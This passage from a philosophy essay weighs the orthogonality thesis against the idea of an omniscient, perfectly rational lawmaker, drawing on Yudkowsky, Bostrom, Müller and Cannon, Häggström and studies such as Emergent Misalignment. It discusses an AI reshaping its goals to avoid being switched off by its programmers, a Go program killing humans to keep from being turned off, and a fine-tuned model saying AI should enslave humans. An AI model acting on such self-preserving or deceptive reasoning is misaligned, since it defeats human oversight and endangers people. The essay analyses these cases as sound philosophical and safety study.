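A reader of Armstrong's essay raised a different objection. An agent may be unable to improve itself beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody knows how to formalise, and that ability might lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong replied that we don't know enough to rule this out or to think it likely, and asked why it would be more plausible than the same claim about mathematical ability. The reader answered that how to make decisions and what to aim at are both questions about what one ought to do, and that philosophers tend to dislike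 arbitrary answers to either. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't clear how giving up a goal because it is arbitrary would help an agent achieve that goal.

### The strong and weak forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal that can feasibly be pursued, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of achieving the goal.

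Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we wouldn't forget to eat. So he thinks an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason at least as well as we would. The strong form would be false if we had to keep such an agent from noticing how pointless its goal was.

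The strong form matters more for the lawmaker, because the weak form could be true even if every unjust agent had to have a blind spot. In that case, no unjust agent could be omniscient. Yudkowsky's example shows that planning for a pointless goal doesn't require a blind spot. It doesn't quite show whether *wanting* the goal for its own sake requires one, because the people in the example want the money.

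### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent that could rewrite itself usually wouldn't replace a bad goal with a better one. Yudkowsky explains why with the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows that he would kill some if he took the pill, so he refuses it. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives a more ordinary example. If I want my football team to win, losing that desire would make a win less likely, because I might join the other side.

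An agent with goal *U* that is thinking of switching to goal *V* judges the switch by *U*, because *U* is the goal it has when it decides. It switches only if

E[*U* | switch to *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*]

where E[*U* | …] is how much of *U* it expects to achieve in each case. In an invented example, an AI that wants paperclips expects to make 1,000,000 if it keeps this goal and 2,000 if it switches to protecting wetlands. It keeps its goal, however good the case for wetlands may be. The same reasoning would keep a just lawmaker just.

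There are exceptions. Suppose the AI's programmers can read its goals, and there is a 95% chance that they will switch it off if it cares only about paperclips. It can then expect only 50,000 paperclips. If it can satisfy the programmers by caring about their wishes as well, and expects to make 300,000 paperclips if it does, it will change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its own final goals:

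- **Social signalling.** If others can see an agent's goals, it may gain by having goals that make them trust it. For example, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care about what the agent's goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may want to become compassionate, as some people do.
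- **Storage costs.** If part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.

People sometimes change their goals knowingly too. A couple who don't especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the point about signalling in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an AI with powerful rivals will change its goals to bargain better, and that in extreme competition all the survivors might end up with nearly the same goals. Whether an agent can keep a given goal would then depend on its environment as well as its intelligence. But they accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies if one agent is far more powerful than all the others. An omniscient ruler whom nobody can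 challenge is in that position. Even AIs with rivals would adopt goals that earned the trust of other powerful agents, and those goals might not help anyone too weak to bargain.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard argument for fearing AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They accept both premises, but hold that the first is about general intelligence, which includes everything people can do, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal and doesn't question the goal.

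Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would have to think like the general, and they see no reason why it would not also ask whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

For example, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

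In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals. He thinks it would rarely revise them, because it would judge any revision by the goals it already had. He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. AlphaGo+++, a hypothetical superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go, can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, so a superintelligence won't believe it.

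This answers the question about utility but not the one about importance. Someone who says that some things matter more than Go doesn't mean that those things help win more games of Go. If it is objectively true that some things matter more than Go, a superintelligence that denies it is mistaken, and an omniscient one would accept it.

Müller and Cannon can also point out that people reflect on their goals and change them. But people usually have many goals, and give one up because it conflicts with others. A minister may stop wanting to be prime minister when she sees that the campaign is hurting her children. Such changes don't show that an agent with only one goal would change it. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what they want.

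The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow view and recognise that preserving ecosystems is better. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what the critics doubt.

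One could also accept Müller and Cannon's distinction and keep the orthogonality thesis. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom is the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing, and argues that more intelligence needn't produce wisdom. On this view, the question about the lawmaker is whether perfect rationality includes wisdom.

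### If there are moral facts to discover

Some moral realists are more optimistic about superintelligence. Peter Singer suggests in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) that if good reasoners are better able to take an impartial point of view, there is some reason to think superintelligent beings would do as much good as they could, even if we made no special effort to ensure it. A related argument is that an AI that could take over the world would have to know calculus, which it can't learn just by looking at the world. If it can discover mathematical truths, it may be able to discover moral truths in much the same way.

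Häggström thinks this would help only if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute each part, and he doubts that all three are true, but he concedes that if they were, most of his case against Müller and Cannon would fail.

These conditions closely match the first three premises of the argument for just laws. The main difference is that an omniscient lawmaker has nothing to learn, whereas a real machine would have to learn the answers to moral questions and may not be able to. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives odds of about 60% that AIs able to work out the correct answers to major moral questions are possible in principle, and points out that we generally can't verify answers in philosophy. For the lawmaker, the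 remaining doubts are whether moral questions have correct answers and whether knowing them is enough to make it act on them.

Dung rejects two arguments that a superintelligence must be moral. The first is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. He replies that this misconstrues the orthogonality thesis, because a superintelligence might be excellent at moral judgment and still keep a goal that is bad for humanity. The second combines moral realism with motivational internalism, and he argues that it misunderstands what internalism implies. The usual forms of internalism do seem too weak to support this argument, since they allow other motives to outweigh the moral one.

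A stronger internalist might hold that what is right necessarily moves everyone who understands it. Yudkowsky says that the orthogonality thesis contradicts this view. An internalist could reply that a paperclip maximiser doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict everything people will ever say about morality. Yudkowsky points out that this makes no practical difference, because the machine is just as dangerous whatever we call its state of mind. But the reply matters for the lawmaker, who couldn't be omniscient without that understanding and so, on this view, would be moved by what is right.

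Yudkowsky also denies that the thesis implies relativism. A paperclip maximiser that takes people apart for their atoms is choosing whichever action leads to more paperclips. It never considers whether paperclips are better than people, so it makes no claim that they are. The possibility of such a machine is therefore not evidence against moral facts. But his description fits an agent that ignores questions about value, and an omniscient lawmaker would know the answers, if there are any. To be a counterexample, the lawmaker would have to know that people matter more than paperclips and make the paperclips anyway.

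Even a superintelligence that acted on the moral facts might not do what we would like. Bostrom considers the possibility that maximising pleasure is the correct morality. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral AI might replace us with something more efficient. He suggests using almost the whole accessible universe to produce pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

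### Intelligence that comes with values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that we can't separate real intelligence from values in the way the thesis suggests. Living things have to keep themselves going, and natural selection has given them preferences that help them do it. An animal spits out a bitter berry without first working out that it might be poisonous. These preferences also direct its attention to what matters and let it ignore nearly everything else.

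Heylighen thinks that without such a filter, no agent could cope with the number of possibilities. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, chess has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is much more complicated than chess. An agent that tried to check every possible plan to find the one that would produce the most paperclips would never finish.

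He may well be right that every real agent needs a filter, but the filter needn't be benevolent. A torturer notices what frightens his victim and ignores everything else. Chess programs, whose only goal is to win, beat every human player without examining all the possible games. Heylighen says that such shortcuts tend to work only for particular problems, which is a fair reason to doubt that a single-minded paperclip maximiser would be easy to build. But the argument is about agents that have to search for a good plan. An omniscient lawmaker doesn't have to search, because it already knows what would follow from every law.

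Heylighen argues more specifically that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce plausible continuations of human writing, and most published writing condemns murder and theft, so they pick up human values along with human knowledge. He thinks a model asked to design the most efficient possible paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

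### What trained AI systems show

In experiments that bear on this claim, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for a utility function that fit their answers. More capable models gave more coherent answers, with fewer cycles like the one in the professor's preferences among his three contracts. But the models' preferences weren't impartial. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave answers implying that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this is right, the more capable models came closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, but their greater capability didn't lead them to give people equal weight.

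The finding is open to doubt, because the models had to pick one of two outcomes. A model with no real preference could still produce a pattern, for example by favouring certain words. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how they presented a question could change a model's apparent preferences. So it isn't clear that the numbers measure anything like a final goal.

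Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

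This result counts against relying on human writing to keep language models good. The model had learned from the same mass of text as before, yet a small amount of further training made it likely to give answers that Heylighen would expect to be extremely rare. The result also suggests that a model's good and bad tendencies are connected, so its goals may vary less freely in practice than on Bostrom's graph. But a connection between one kind of bad conduct and another doesn't show that intelligence is connected to goodness.

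Betley and colleagues found the effect less often on a broader set of questions, and other researchers have found it much weaker in some smaller models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced much of it to patterns inside the model associated with a toxic character, and largely reversed it with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. The model may therefore have been playing a character rather than pursuing that character's goals.

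Existing models are neither omniscient nor perfectly rational, so these experiments don't show what an ideal lawmaker would do. If more capable models behaved better, that wouldn't show much either, because their developers work hard to make them behave well. The experiments are better evidence against the idea that good values come automatically with capability. The AI Economist, for instance, learned to set taxes for whichever objective its designers gave it. Dung also thinks current AI research gives additional reasons to believe that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

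### From intelligence to omniscience

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, argues that Bostrom shows only that a hostile superintelligence is possible, while people who cite him often treat it as likely. This is a serious objection to the case for fearing AI, but it doesn't matter here, because one possible counterexample refutes the claim that an omniscient, perfectly rational lawmaker would necessarily pass just laws. The orthogonality thesis also allows for just lawmakers at any level of intelligence, so it gives us no reason to expect injustice.

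The greater difficulty is that Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, and the lawmaker is also omniscient. If Hume was wrong and some beliefs about justice can motivate by themselves, most of Bostrom's defenses of the thesis don't apply to an omniscient being. Such a being knows every truth, so it can't lack the motivating beliefs or a faculty needed to understand the moral facts. It also can't be an alien mind without beliefs, because knowing something normally involves believing it. But it could still have a desire strong enough to override what it knows about justice.

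As with Caligula, whether a perfectly rational lawmaker could have such a desire depends on whether rationality requires good final goals. Bostrom set that question aside by writing about intelligence instead of rationality, so his thesis doesn't settle it.
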